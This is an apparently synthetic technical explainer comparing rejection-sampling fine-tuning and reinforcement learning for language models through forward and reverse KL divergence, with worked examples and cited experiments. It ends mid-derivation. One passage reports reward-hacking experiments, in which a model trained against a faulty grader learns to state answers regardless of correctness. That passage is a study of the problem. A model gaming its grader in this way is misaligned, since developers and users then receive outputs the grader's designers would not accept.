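# Forward and reverse KL in filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

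## Filtering, reinforcement learning and the two directions of KL divergence

Developers first train a large language model to continue text from a large corpus, then train it further so that its answers are more often correct, safe or pleasant to read. Much of this later training uses text that the model wrote. Developers sample its answers to a set of prompts, score them with a grader, and use the scores to update the model. The grader may be a program that compares a final number with the known solution, or a reward model, which is a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

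A developer with a model and a grader can train the model in two ways. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) discards the answers that the grader rejects and trains the model to imitate the rest. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the model to raise its expected score. Both are common. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call RFT a standard method for training language-model agents; on software-repair tasks it means dropping every run whose patch fails the tests. Some developers alternate between the two methods. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents in the physical world, describes an RFT stage between two RL stages. The RL-trained model writes four candidate solutions per query, and the developers then use about a million filtered examples to train a fresh copy of the model from the pretraining checkpoint.

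Researchers disagree about how filtered fine-tuning differs from reinforcement learning (RL). Some explain the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and whose value depends on which distribution comes first. They say filtering minimises the divergence in one direction and preserves the model's variety, while RL minimises it in the other direction and narrows the model to a few outputs. Others see the imitation of accepted answers as RL without the penalties for bad answers, and expect it to fail in the same ways. A third group thinks the direction of the divergence matters less than the target distribution.

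### One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The base model is the model before the training in question, and a(y) is the probability that it produces output y for a given prompt. A round of RFT samples outputs from a(y), filters them, and fits the model to those that remain.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared RFT and RL on one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using a family of counting puzzles whose answer is always a single integer. For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 completions from the base model for each of 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, 19,200 in all. A program served as a binary grader, giving each completion 1 if its final integer was correct and 0 otherwise. Chaudhry kept the completions that scored 1 and removed exact duplicates, which left 7,961. The last step was ordinary supervised fine-tuning by maximum likelihood, which changes the parameters to make the kept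 texts more probable, token by token.

The acceptance rate, written A, is the probability that a base-model output passes a binary grader. It varies widely from prompt to prompt, which affects the makeup of the training set. The base model had solved 34 of the 100 mixed prompts at most once each in eight tries. Those 34 prompts supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept completions, and five prompts in the set supplied none. RFT data is therefore weighted towards what the model can already do, unless the developer rebalances it.

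Within a single prompt, filtering preserves the relative probabilities of the accepted outputs, so one that was twice as probable as another stays twice as probable. The resulting distribution, the filtered model, is the base model conditioned on acceptance. It assigns probability a(y)/A to each accepted output y and zero to the others.

A learned reward model returns a numerical score, so the developer has to decide which completions to keep. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two common rules: keeping the best completion for each prompt, or keeping the best completions overall. In an example with five prompts and four completions each, the first rule keeps one completion per prompt. The second keeps the five highest-scoring completions, so a prompt with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 contributes two and a prompt whose best score is 0.6 contributes none. Lambert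 also remarks that the literature has no canonical explanation of why rejection sampling works as well as it does, although many prominent training pipelines have relied on it.

Iterated RFT repeats the round, sampling each time from the newest model.

### One policy-gradient step

The usual RL method for language models starts from the question of how a small change in the parameters would change the expected reward. For one prompt, the expected reward J is the sum over all outputs of π(y) r(y), where π is the current model and r(y) is the grader's score. The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), so the gradient of J becomes an average over the model's own samples:

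∇J = E[ r(y) ∇ log π(y) ], with y sampled from π.

A training program can estimate this without access to the grader's internals. It samples outputs, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. This kind of update is called a policy gradient, where "policy" is the RL term for the model that produces the outputs.

The raw estimate is noisy, especially when most rewards are exactly 0 or 1. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward for the same prompt, and call the difference the advantage. As Lambert explains, a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and so a constant reward contributes zero expected gradient. The baseline does, however, substantially change the update from an individual sample. If a model writes eight answers to a prompt and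 two are correct, the baseline is 0.25, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. The update now raises the log-probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones.

Chaudhry used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that computes the baseline from a group of samples for the same prompt and divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Each step sampled eight completions for each of eight prompts, made one update, and then sampled again from the updated model. Over 300 steps this comes to 19,200 completions, the same number that RFT drew in advance. When all eight completions in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the model at that step. This hardly ever happens at an acceptance rate of one half, but at one in a hundred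 only about 8% of groups contain any success, and the rest are wasted.

Training is on-policy when the outputs used for each update come from the current model. Chaudhry's GRPO run was on-policy at every step. His single-round RFT run was on-policy only at the start, because it then made nearly 2,000 updates on samples from the starting model. Iterated RFT, which Chaudhry ran with three rounds of sampling, falls between these two, as does the common RL practice of making up to four updates on each batch before drawing a new one.

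Many RL set-ups also penalize the model for drifting away from the base model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty as β log(π(y)/a(y)), which is subtracted from the reward of each output y, with β setting its strength. Averaged over the model's samples, the penalty is β times a KL divergence. Chaudhry set β to zero, as several recent recipes do.

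### KL divergence in two directions

For two distributions p and q over the same outputs, the definition is

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous quantities. With natural logarithms, as here, the unit is the nat. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh list the basic properties: the divergence is never negative, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric, which disqualifies it as a distance in the mathematical sense.

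Let p be the target, the distribution a developer would like the model to have, and q the model's distribution. Forward KL is KL(p || q) and reverse KL is KL(q || p). In each case, the average is taken over the first distribution. If the target gives an output probability 0.20 and the model gives it only 0.001, that output adds 0.20 × log 200, or about 1.06 nats, to the forward KL. It adds only about −0.005 nats to the reverse KL, because the model so rarely produces it. If the two probabilities were swapped, the two contributions would swap too. So forward KL is large when the model gives little probability to outputs the target produces, and reverse KL is large when the model produces outputs that are rare under the target.

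The KL penalty for drift in RL also takes the model being trained as its first argument, but its second argument is the base model. The base model is easy to confuse with the target, which is a different distribution.

The standard illustration has a target with two peaks and a model that can only have one. Let the target p be an equal mixture of two narrow normal curves, centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and fit a single normal curve q to it. Minimising the forward KL, KL(p || q), means maximising the average log-probability under q of points drawn from p. The best-fitting normal curve has the same mean and variance as the target. The mean is 0 and the variance is 3² + 0.5² = 9.25, so the standard deviation is about 3.04. This broad curve is centred in the gap between the peaks and puts roughly 49% of its probability between −2 and +2, where the target has about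 2%. Other notes from the University of Edinburgh warn that matching the mean of a two-peaked distribution can centre the fit on implausible values.

Under reverse KL, the best single curve covers one of the peaks and has roughly that peak's width. Missing the other peak adds little to the divergence. The target has half its probability there, so the model's density on its own peak is about twice the target's, and the divergence is about log 2, or 0.69 nats.

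| Single normal curve | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3.04 | 1.11 | 5.76 |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 0.5 | 35.3 | 0.69 |

Forward KL is called mode-covering because it spreads the fit over every high-probability region, or mode, of the target. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because it concentrates the fit on one or a few of them. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that for a mixture of non-overlapping components, the reverse KL of any one component against the whole is −log of that component's weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the reverse KL is 0.11 nats for the heavier component and 2.30 for the lighter. The best single-component fit is therefore the heavier one, with a divergence of only 0.11 nats even though it omits a tenth of the target. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021), which studies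 both divergences in RL, points out that gradient descent on the reverse KL can still end on a worse mode, depending on where it started.

All of this depends on the fitted family being too simple. A single normal curve cannot have two peaks, so every fit is wrong somewhere, and the direction of the divergence determines where. This is called misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target. If the model can itself be a mixture of two normal curves, it can match the target exactly, and both divergences reach their minimum of zero at that match. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows the two cases side by side. A language model, with its billions of parameters, may be closer to the flexible case.

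### An example with five answers

Text outputs are discrete and a grader marks each as right or wrong, so normal curves model them poorly. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) uses an example small enough to compute by hand, in which a prompt has five possible answers and the first three are correct.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
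| Grader's score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

The acceptance rate is 0.10 + 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.50, and dividing each accepted answer's probability by 0.50 gives the filtered model. Answer 2 is 2.2 times as probable as answer 1 before and after filtering.

If a round of RFT in this example draws 1,000 samples, about 500 pass the grader, split roughly 100, 220 and 180 among the three correct answers. A flexible enough model fitted to these counts by maximum likelihood reproduces the filtered model. But if the developer removed exact duplicates, as Chaudhry did, only one copy of each correct answer would remain, and the fitted model would give each a probability of one third. Removing duplicates presumably matters much less with long chains of reasoning, because two samples are rarely identical.

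In a policy-gradient step from the same base model, the average reward is 0.50, so correct answers have an advantage of +0.50 and wrong ones −0.50. If the model has one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the expected gradient for each score is the answer's probability times its advantage, which gives +0.05, +0.11, +0.09, −0.125 and −0.125. These gradients sum to zero. The step changes the probabilities, so the next step starts from a new average reward and new samples.

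The two directions of KL also differ sharply in this example. Filtering doubles the probability of every accepted answer, so KL(filtered || base) is log 2, or 0.69 nats. In general it is −log A, where A is the acceptance rate, so a stricter grader or a weaker base model increases it. At an acceptance rate of 1%, it is 4.6 nats. KL(base || filtered) is infinite, because the base model gives half its probability to answers that have zero probability under the filtered model.

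### Variety and grader errors

In either kind of training, the model may lose useful variety, or the grader may reward the wrong outputs.

The most direct measure of variety is entropy, −Σ p(y) log p(y), which is zero when one output has all the probability and highest when all outputs are equally likely. In the five-answer example, the base model has an entropy of 1.57 nats and the filtered model 1.05. A model that always gives answer 2 has an entropy of zero but earns the same expected reward as the filtered model, 1, so expected reward under a binary grader doesn't distinguish the two. A fall in entropy can be harmless, as in the drop from 1.57 to 1.05, which comes entirely from removing wrong answers.

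For problems with a checkable solution, researchers more often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On a single prompt with acceptance rate A, it equals 1 − (1 − A)^k. Over a set of prompts, pass@1 measures how reliable a single attempt is, and pass@k for large k measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at all. The two can rank models in opposite orders. A model that solves every problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@64 above 99%, while a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. The gap is large in practice too. Chaudhry's base model got 42.5% of its sampled answers right on the test problems, but it solved 98% of the first hundred problems within 64 attempts. However, pass@k misses some kinds of variety. A model that had memorised one proof for every theorem would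 score perfectly at every k.

How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who asks one question and reads one answer mostly cares about pass@1. Kruszewski and colleagues work on formal theorem proving, where a program checks each attempt, so a hundred failures waste only computing time, and a rare line of argument may be the only way to prove a hard theorem. GX-Chen and colleagues add creative writing and scientific discovery as uses where this matters, along with training itself, since an RL run can reinforce only what the model still sometimes produces.

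Reward hacking means scoring well with the grader through outputs that the grader's designers would not accept. It is possible because the score is a proxy. A reward model predicts human approval with some error, and even an answer-checking program may look only at the last line. Chaudhry tested bad graders in two control runs that used the same GRPO recipe and changed only the reward. Rewards assigned by coin flip lowered the model's accuracy, measured on its single most probable continuation, from 67.3% to 47.7%. With a reward for stating any explicit final answer, right or wrong, accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 78.7% with the correct grader. The model did learn to state an answer, and the share of completions that did so rose to 99%. Its accuracy over random samples also improved, from 42.5% to 60.3%, probably because the base model had often failed to state an answer clearly. Each control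 was run only once, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

If the grader in the five-answer example has the same fault and accepts answer 4, which is wrong, the acceptance rate rises to 0.75 and the filtered model becomes (0.13, 0.29, 0.24, 0.33, 0). Answer 4 is now the most probable answer. In a policy-gradient step from the base model, the baseline is 0.75, so answer 4 has an advantage of +0.25, the same as each correct answer.

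## The view that filtering covers the target and reinforcement learning narrows it

Researchers who hold this view specify a target distribution for the model, then work out which divergence from that target a training method minimises. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) did this for filters in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) did it for RL with a KL penalty in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Kruszewski and colleagues presented the two results together, and Dymetman studied the case of a binary grader in detail. The group is small, and Dymetman also co-wrote the papers led by Khalifa and Kruszewski.

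Two short derivations show that RFT minimises a forward KL and that KL-penalised RL minimises a reverse KL. The claim that RL therefore narrows the model is less certain, because it also depends on the assumption that the model cannot match its target.

### Expected reward does not protect variety

Korbak and colleagues begin with RL without a KL penalty. If one output has the highest reward, a model maximizes expected reward by always producing that output. They call this distribution collapse. Neither better exploration nor a better grader prevents it. Even if the top-scoring output really is the best one, few developers want a model that produces nothing else. They concede that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may want only the best one, but reply that a full distribution still lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that a vote over many sampled answers often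 beats the single most probable answer.

A binary grader creates a different problem, because many outputs share the top reward. This is why the filtered model and a single-answer model tie in the five-answer example. Dymetman points out that plain expected reward is the same for every fully correct distribution. It favours neither variety nor repetition, so which of these distributions training reaches depends on the starting point, the sampling noise and the optimiser.

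### Maximum likelihood on accepted samples is forward KL

Write v(y) for the grader's verdict, 1 or 0, and p\*(y) = a(y)v(y)/A for the filtered model. RFT raises the average log-probability that the model π gives to the accepted samples. Over many samples this average approaches Σ p\*(y) log π(y). The training loss is its negative, and adding and subtracting Σ p\*(y) log p\*(y) splits the loss in two:

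−Σ p\*(y) log π(y) = Σ p\*(y) log( p\*(y) / π(y) ) − Σ p\*(y) log p\*(y) = KL(p\* || π) + H(p\*).

H(p\*) is the entropy of the filtered model, which depends on the base model and the grader but not on π. Any change to π that lowers the loss therefore lowers the forward KL by the same amount. In the five-answer example, the loss starts at 1.74 nats, the sum of the forward KL from the filtered model to the base model (0.69) and the entropy (1.05). The lowest loss training can reach is 1.05 nats.

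The loss contains a term −p\*(y) log π(y) for every accepted output, and this term grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero. Filtering therefore covers the target in the sense that a model incurs a large loss if it stops producing answer 1, however well it does on answers 2 and 3.

The derivation applies to a single prompt with unlimited samples. Over many prompts, a developer who keeps every accepted sample minimises a sum of forward KLs weighted by each prompt's acceptance rate, so a prompt with A = 0.5 counts fifty times as much as one with A = 0.01. A finite pool also weakens the protection, because an output that the filter would accept but that was never sampled contributes nothing to the loss. Kruszewski and colleagues add that RFT can overfit to its pool.

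### Targets of other filters

The same argument applies to any rule that selects or weights base-model samples. Each rule implies a target distribution, and maximum likelihood training on the selected or weighted samples minimises the forward KL from that target to the model.

| Rule | The target is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Keep outputs that pass a binary grader | a(y) if accepted, otherwise 0 |
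| Keep outputs with a score of at least t | a(y) if r(y) ≥ t, otherwise 0 |
| Draw n outputs and keep the best | a(y) F(y)^(n−1) |
| Keep every output with weight exp(r(y)/β) | a(y) exp(r(y)/β) |

A score threshold turns a learned reward model into a binary grader. If the top tenth of outputs pass, the filtered model's KL divergence from the base model is log 10, or 2.30 nats.

For best-of-n, F(y) is the probability that a base-model output scores lower than y, and the formula assumes that no two outputs tie. The other n − 1 independent outputs all score lower than y with probability F(y)^(n−1). The target depends only on the ranking of the scores, and no output becomes more than n times as probable as it was under the base model. The target's divergence from the base model is log n − (n−1)/n, or 0.64 nats for n = 4. Ties are common with a binary grader. If the developer always keeps one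 of the n outputs and breaks ties at random, the kept output is correct with probability 1 − (1 − A)^n. At n = 4 that is 94% for a prompt with A = 0.5 but only 4% for one with A = 0.01, so nearly all the training examples for the harder prompt would be wrong.

Exponential weights give the reward-tilted distribution,

p_β(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A small β favours high scores strongly, and a large β leaves the base model almost unchanged. Khalifa and colleagues used weights of this form to control the makeup of a model's output as a whole. Their base model wrote biographies, about 7% of them of women, and they wanted 50%. The closest distribution to the base model with that property gives each biography of a woman about 12.5 times the weight of any other. The model they trained towards this target reached about 36%.

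### RL with a KL penalty is reverse KL

With the KL penalty included, the RL objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π || a), with y sampled from π.

To see what this has to do with the tilted distribution, expand the reverse KL from π to p_β. By definition, log p_β(y) = log a(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Substituting this gives

KL(π || p_β) = E[ log π(y) − log a(y) − r(y)/β ] + log Z = KL(π || a) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z.

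The first two terms on the right are −J(π)/β, and so

J(π) = β ( log Z − KL(π || p_β) ).

Z depends on the base model, the grader and β, but not on π, so raising J always lowers the reverse KL to the tilted distribution. This holds for every π, including when the search is limited to models that a given network can represent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard method for approximating Bayesian posteriors.

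Korbak and colleagues interpret KL-penalised RL as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. The KL penalty, which had looked like a patch for collapse, then follows from the choice of target. They also argue that the method works because it fits a target distribution, not because it pursues reward. RL without the KL term degenerates, they say, while non-RL methods that minimise a KL divergence, such as the forward-KL method of Khalifa and colleagues, do well.

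The identity applies only to the penalised objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping the run once the model has drifted a certain distance, and expresses doubt that the formal result carries over to early stopping. When β is zero, as in Chaudhry's runs and several recent recipes, there is no tilted target, and the objective again has the same value for every fully correct distribution. For such runs, "RL minimises reverse KL" describes a limiting case at best.

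The effect of a given β also depends on the base model. With a binary grader, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). For a target that is correct 90% of the time, Dymetman computes a β of 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. A base model already at 90% needs no tilt, which corresponds to an infinite β. He suggests that developers specify the share of correct answers they want and derive β from it.

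### The filtered model as a limit

Among all distributions that never produce a rejected output, the filtered model is the closest to the base model. The proof takes one line. If q puts all its probability on accepted outputs, then a(y) = A p\*(y) wherever q(y) is positive, and so

KL(q || a) = KL(q || p\*) + log(1/A).

The last term is constant, and the first term reaches its minimum of zero only at q = p\*. In the five-answer example, the filtered model is 0.69 nats from the base model, a model that always gives answer 2 is 1.51 nats away, and one that always gives answer 1 is 2.30 nats away. This result formalizes the claim that filtering removes the errors and changes nothing else.

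Dymetman connects this to RL by letting β shrink. The share of wrong answers in the tilted distribution falls quickly, though none reaches zero probability, and the correct answers keep their relative probabilities throughout.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | KL(p\* \|\| row) | KL(row \|\| p\*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, β = 0.455 | 0.180 | 0.396 | 0.324 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.105 | infinite |
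| Tilted, β = 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.007 | infinite |
| Filtered model p\* | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward KL from the filtered model to the tilted one is log(1 + ((1−A)/A) exp(−1/β)), which goes to zero as β does. The reverse KL is infinite for every positive β, as it is for the base model and for any other model that can still produce an output the filter rejects. This includes every standard language model, because the output layer gives each possible token a probability above zero. A developer therefore cannot train a language model by minimising the reverse KL, KL(π || p\*), but can minimise the forward KL, KL(p\* || π), which is finite.

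If the model could represent any distribution and the optimiser always found the best one, KL-regularised RL with a tiny β would end up almost exactly where RFT does, at the filtered model, and RL would lose no variety.

### When the model cannot match the target

Dymetman argues that real models fall short of the filtered model and that a small β then rewards narrowness. For two models π and π′ that are correct with probability μ and μ′, the definition of J gives

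J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β ( KL(π′ || a) − KL(π || a) ).

As β shrinks, the second term fades. Any advantage in accuracy eventually outweighs any difference in distance from the base model.

He illustrates this with four candidate models for the five-answer example. The names in the table are only labels, and the last three columns show J at three values of β.

| Candidate | Answers 1 to 5 | Correct | KL(π \|\| a) | KL(p\* \|\| π) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
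|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Broad | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 93% | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Narrow | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 1.22 | 0.91 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |
| Single-answer | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 2.30 | infinite | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.977 |

Broad is the filtered model with 7% errors mixed in. Narrow gives wrong answers only 2% of the time, but it gives answer 3 in 88% of cases. Broad is much closer to the filtered model, both in forward KL and in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), which is 0.07 for Broad and 0.54 for Narrow. However, Narrow has a higher J than Broad when β is below about 0.064. The single-answer model also has a higher J than Broad when β is below 0.038, and a higher J than Narrow when β is below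 0.019.

The filtered model has the highest J in all three columns, so a developer who could reach it would not need to choose among the other three. The order of those three by J at β = 0.01 is the reverse of their order at β = 0.1. Broad always ranks first among them by forward KL, which does not depend on β.

A language model may be unable to reproduce the filtered model. Because it writes one token at a time, it would have to multiply the base model's probability for each next token by a ratio: the chance that the text will eventually pass the grader if that token comes next, divided by the chance before the token was chosen. This requires accurately predicting the grader's verdict from every partial text. Always writing the same correct text is far easier, because the model need only memorise one token at each position. Dymetman cites proofs that for some base models and some simple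 graders, no model that writes one token at a time can match the filtered model. He also cites a suspicion that this can be true even of a grader that looks for one particular word. He concludes that a small β drives a misspecified model towards a few correct outputs, but describes this as a qualitative prediction and not a guarantee.

### A toy language model with three tokens

Dymetman tested the prediction on a model small enough that everything could be computed exactly. Outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the grader accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. In the base model, each token depends on all the previous ones, and about 35% of outputs are correct. In the trained model, the third token can depend on the second but not on the first, so the model cannot represent the filtered model. Dymetman started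 the trained model as close to the base model as this restriction allows and ran gradient ascent on J for a range of β.

At β = 0.5, the model still spread its output over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2), which it can produce by copying the previous token. It produced (0,0,0) 97% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.01. Its entropy fell from about 3.1 nats to 0.04 nats, compared with about 2.0 nats for the filtered model. Its total variation distance from the filtered model settled near 0.67, while the best handicapped model that Dymetman found is at a distance of 0.37. Eight random base models showed the same pattern.

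The forward-KL optimum within the same handicapped family has a forward KL of about 1.0, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed model. But it is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. It covers the correct sequences by also producing many wrong ones, because it cannot make the last token match the first, so its coverage is of little use to someone who needs a right answer on the first try.

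Misspecification explains only part of the collapse, however. To be correct every time, a handicapped model must pair each second token with a single choice of first and third token, so it can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. Full accuracy in this family therefore requires some narrowing, but not the further drop from three sequences to one. A model that divided its probability among three correct sequences in the base model's proportions would be just as accurate as one that always produces (0,0,0), and closer to the base model. It would therefore have a higher J at every β, but gradient ascent did not find it.

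Dymetman reports that training with a small β still collapsed even after he removed the handicap so that the model could represent the filtered model exactly. Starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the problem substantially. He attributes the collapse to the steep early pull towards accuracy, which carries the model into a narrow solution before it gets near the target. So part of the narrowing in the toy example comes from the optimiser's path rather than from the best fit under reverse KL.

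### An early comparison on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues compared the two directions on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, well before these arguments about binary graders. They trained it to satisfy 17 constraints, one at a time. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a topical list, and four required a label from a classifier, such as "very positive". Some of the words were rare. Simple filtering for "vampire" would have kept only about 9 of every 100,000 base-model outputs.

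Their method minimises the forward KL from the filtered model without relying on such luck. It samples outputs from a model q, initially the base model, and weights each one by p\*(y)/q(y) in a maximum-likelihood update. Whenever the model being trained gets closer to the target than q is, it replaces q, and more of the samples pass the filter.

The baselines were plain policy gradient and policy gradient with a KL penalty. Plain policy gradient reached the highest reward early, but its texts were full of repeated words. The penalised version got slightly more reward than the forward-KL method but had less variety. In 10,000 samples from its run on the "very positive" label, two texts made up 80% of the output, one of them a line thanking readers for supporting journalism. The forward-KL models had the best diversity scores overall. After 30,000 steps, some of their outputs still broke the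 constraints, though the share that passed was still rising.

This fits the view well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the KL's direction, because the runs also differed in their targets and algorithms. The target was a tilted distribution in the penalised runs and the filtered model in the forward-KL runs.

### A family of divergences between the two

Kruszewski and colleagues built a method that changes the direction and keeps the target fixed. It uses the α-divergence, which for α between 0 and 1 is

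D_α(π || p) = ( 1 − Σ π(y)^α p(y)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1−α) ).

As α approaches 0, this becomes the forward KL, KL(p || π), and as α approaches 1, it becomes the reverse KL, KL(π || p). When α is below 1, it stays finite even if the target is the filtered model and π still makes mistakes.

They prove that for such a target the divergence splits into two parts. Let m be the probability that π's output is correct, and let π_c be π conditioned on being correct. Then

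D_α(π || p\*) = (1 − m^α) / ( α(1−α) ) + m^α D_α(π_c || p\*).

The first part is a penalty for errors, and the second measures how badly π distributes probability among correct answers. Near α = 0, the error penalty is just −log m. Broad then scores 0.07, all for errors, while Narrow scores 0.02 for errors and 0.89 for its uneven distribution over correct answers. At α = 0.99, the error penalties are 7.0 for Broad and 2.0 for Narrow, and Narrow's uneven distribution adds only 0.6. Narrow has the lower total once α exceeds about 0.92. Raising α thus has much the same effect as lowering β in KL-regularised RL, since in both cases accuracy comes to outweigh everything else.

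Each sampled output gets a reward of (p\*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, up to a constant factor and with a cap on very large values. Wrong outputs have p\*(y) = 0 and always get −1. For correct outputs, the ratio p\*(y)/π(y) is above 1 when the model produces the output less often than the target does, and below 1 when it produces it more often. If the model being trained is Narrow, the ratio is 8.8 for answer 2, which it underproduces, and 0.41 for answer 3, which it overproduces. Before the 1 is subtracted, the rewards for these two answers are 8.8 and 0.41 at α = 0, 3.0 and 0.64 at α = 0.5, and 1.02 and 0.99 at α = 0.99. At α = 0.99 the two correct answers therefore earn practically the same reward, which makes the method effectively ordinary policy gradient with a binary grader.

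RFT sits at the other end. At α = 0 the update, leaving out the constant baseline, is the average of (p\*(y)/π(y)) ∇ log π(y) over samples from π. The same average over samples from the base model needs the ratio p\*(y)/a(y) instead, which equals v(y)/A:

E_π[ (p\*(y)/π(y)) ∇ log π(y) ] = (1/A) E_a[ v(y) ∇ log π(y) ].

The right-hand side is maximum likelihood on accepted base-model samples, apart from the factor 1/A, which is constant for a given prompt. RFT is therefore the forward-KL case with a fixed set of samples from the base model. The full method keeps sampling from the improving model, so it wastes fewer samples and never runs out of new ones.

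In experiments on formal theorem proving, low values of α gave better coverage and high values gave better accuracy on a single attempt. Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the filtered model is a sound target and that the loss of diversity comes from the divergence used to approximate it. They leave open whether the divergence matters because it changes the best model that training can reach or because it changes the path training takes. To test this, they suggest raising α gradually during a run. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at high α from the start, the path would be at least partly responsible.

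## The view that filtered fine-tuning is a policy gradient without negative samples

RFT is closer to reinforcement learning when the accepted samples come from the current model. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed this out in *STaR*, which describes the Self-Taught Reasoner, an early method for training a model on its own reasoning. A model writes out its reasoning for every question in a training set, and the developer fine-tunes the original model on the texts that end in the right answer. The new model then writes the next batch. Zelikman and colleagues wrote down the gradient of expected reward for a grader that scores each sample 0 or 1. They observed that failed samples drop out of the gradient because their reward is zero, which has the same effect as filtering them out.

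Several groups have since built on this remark, viewing RFT as RL without penalties for bad answers and expecting it to share RL's weaknesses. The identity behind this view is exact, but much of the RFT that developers run doesn't meet its conditions.

### The gradient of imitation on fresh samples

Let v(y) be the grader's verdict, 1 or 0, and let m be the probability that an output of the current model π passes. At the start of training m equals the acceptance rate A. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward is m itself, and the policy gradient with a baseline of zero is

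∇m = E[ v(y) ∇ log π(y) ], with y sampled from π.

Suppose a developer draws N fresh outputs from π, discards the rejected ones, and takes one maximum-likelihood step on the rest. If the developer divides the summed gradient by N, its expected value is the right-hand side of this equation. The rejected outputs add nothing to either gradient, because RFT discards them and the policy gradient multiplies them by zero. Dividing by the number of accepted outputs instead makes the step about 1/m times as long and leaves its expected direction almost unchanged for a single prompt.

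The five-answer example confirms this. With one adjustable score per answer, a step that lowers the forward KL changes each score in proportion to the target's probability minus the model's. From the base model, these differences are (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, −0.25, −0.25). The policy-gradient step from the same model is half as large in every entry, because m is 0.50. Both methods make the wrong answers less likely, even though RFT never trains on one, because probabilities sum to one and raising those of the correct answers lowers the others.

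*RL's Razor* (2025) contains a theorem that connects this identity to the KL view. The theorem describes policy gradient with a binary grader as repeatedly filtering the current model and then moving the model towards the filtered version by lowering the forward KL. Every such policy-gradient step is therefore also a forward-KL step, so the slogan that RFT follows forward KL while RL follows reverse KL does not distinguish the two methods here.

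The two differ in whether the target changes during training. RFT on a fixed set of base-model samples always targets the filtered version of the base model, so its loss always penalises a model that stops producing answer 1. With fresh samples, the target is the filtered version of the current model. If the current model stops producing answer 1, the answer also disappears from the target, and no term in the objective brings it back.

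Both methods also require that the model already succeed sometimes. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop eventually stopped solving new problems, because failed questions gave it no training signal. So they showed the model the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had never seen the hint. The identity no longer applies with this change, because the hinted texts are not samples from the model's ordinary distribution.

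### Setting negative advantages to zero

With the average reward m as the baseline, an accepted output has an advantage of 1 − m and a rejected one has −m. The truncated binary advantage sets the negative value to zero and keeps the positive one. For a single prompt, this changes the length of the expected update but not its direction.

To see why, let g₊ be the average of ∇ log π(y) over accepted outputs and g₋ the average over rejected ones. The average over all outputs is zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

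m g₊ + (1 − m) g₋ = 0.

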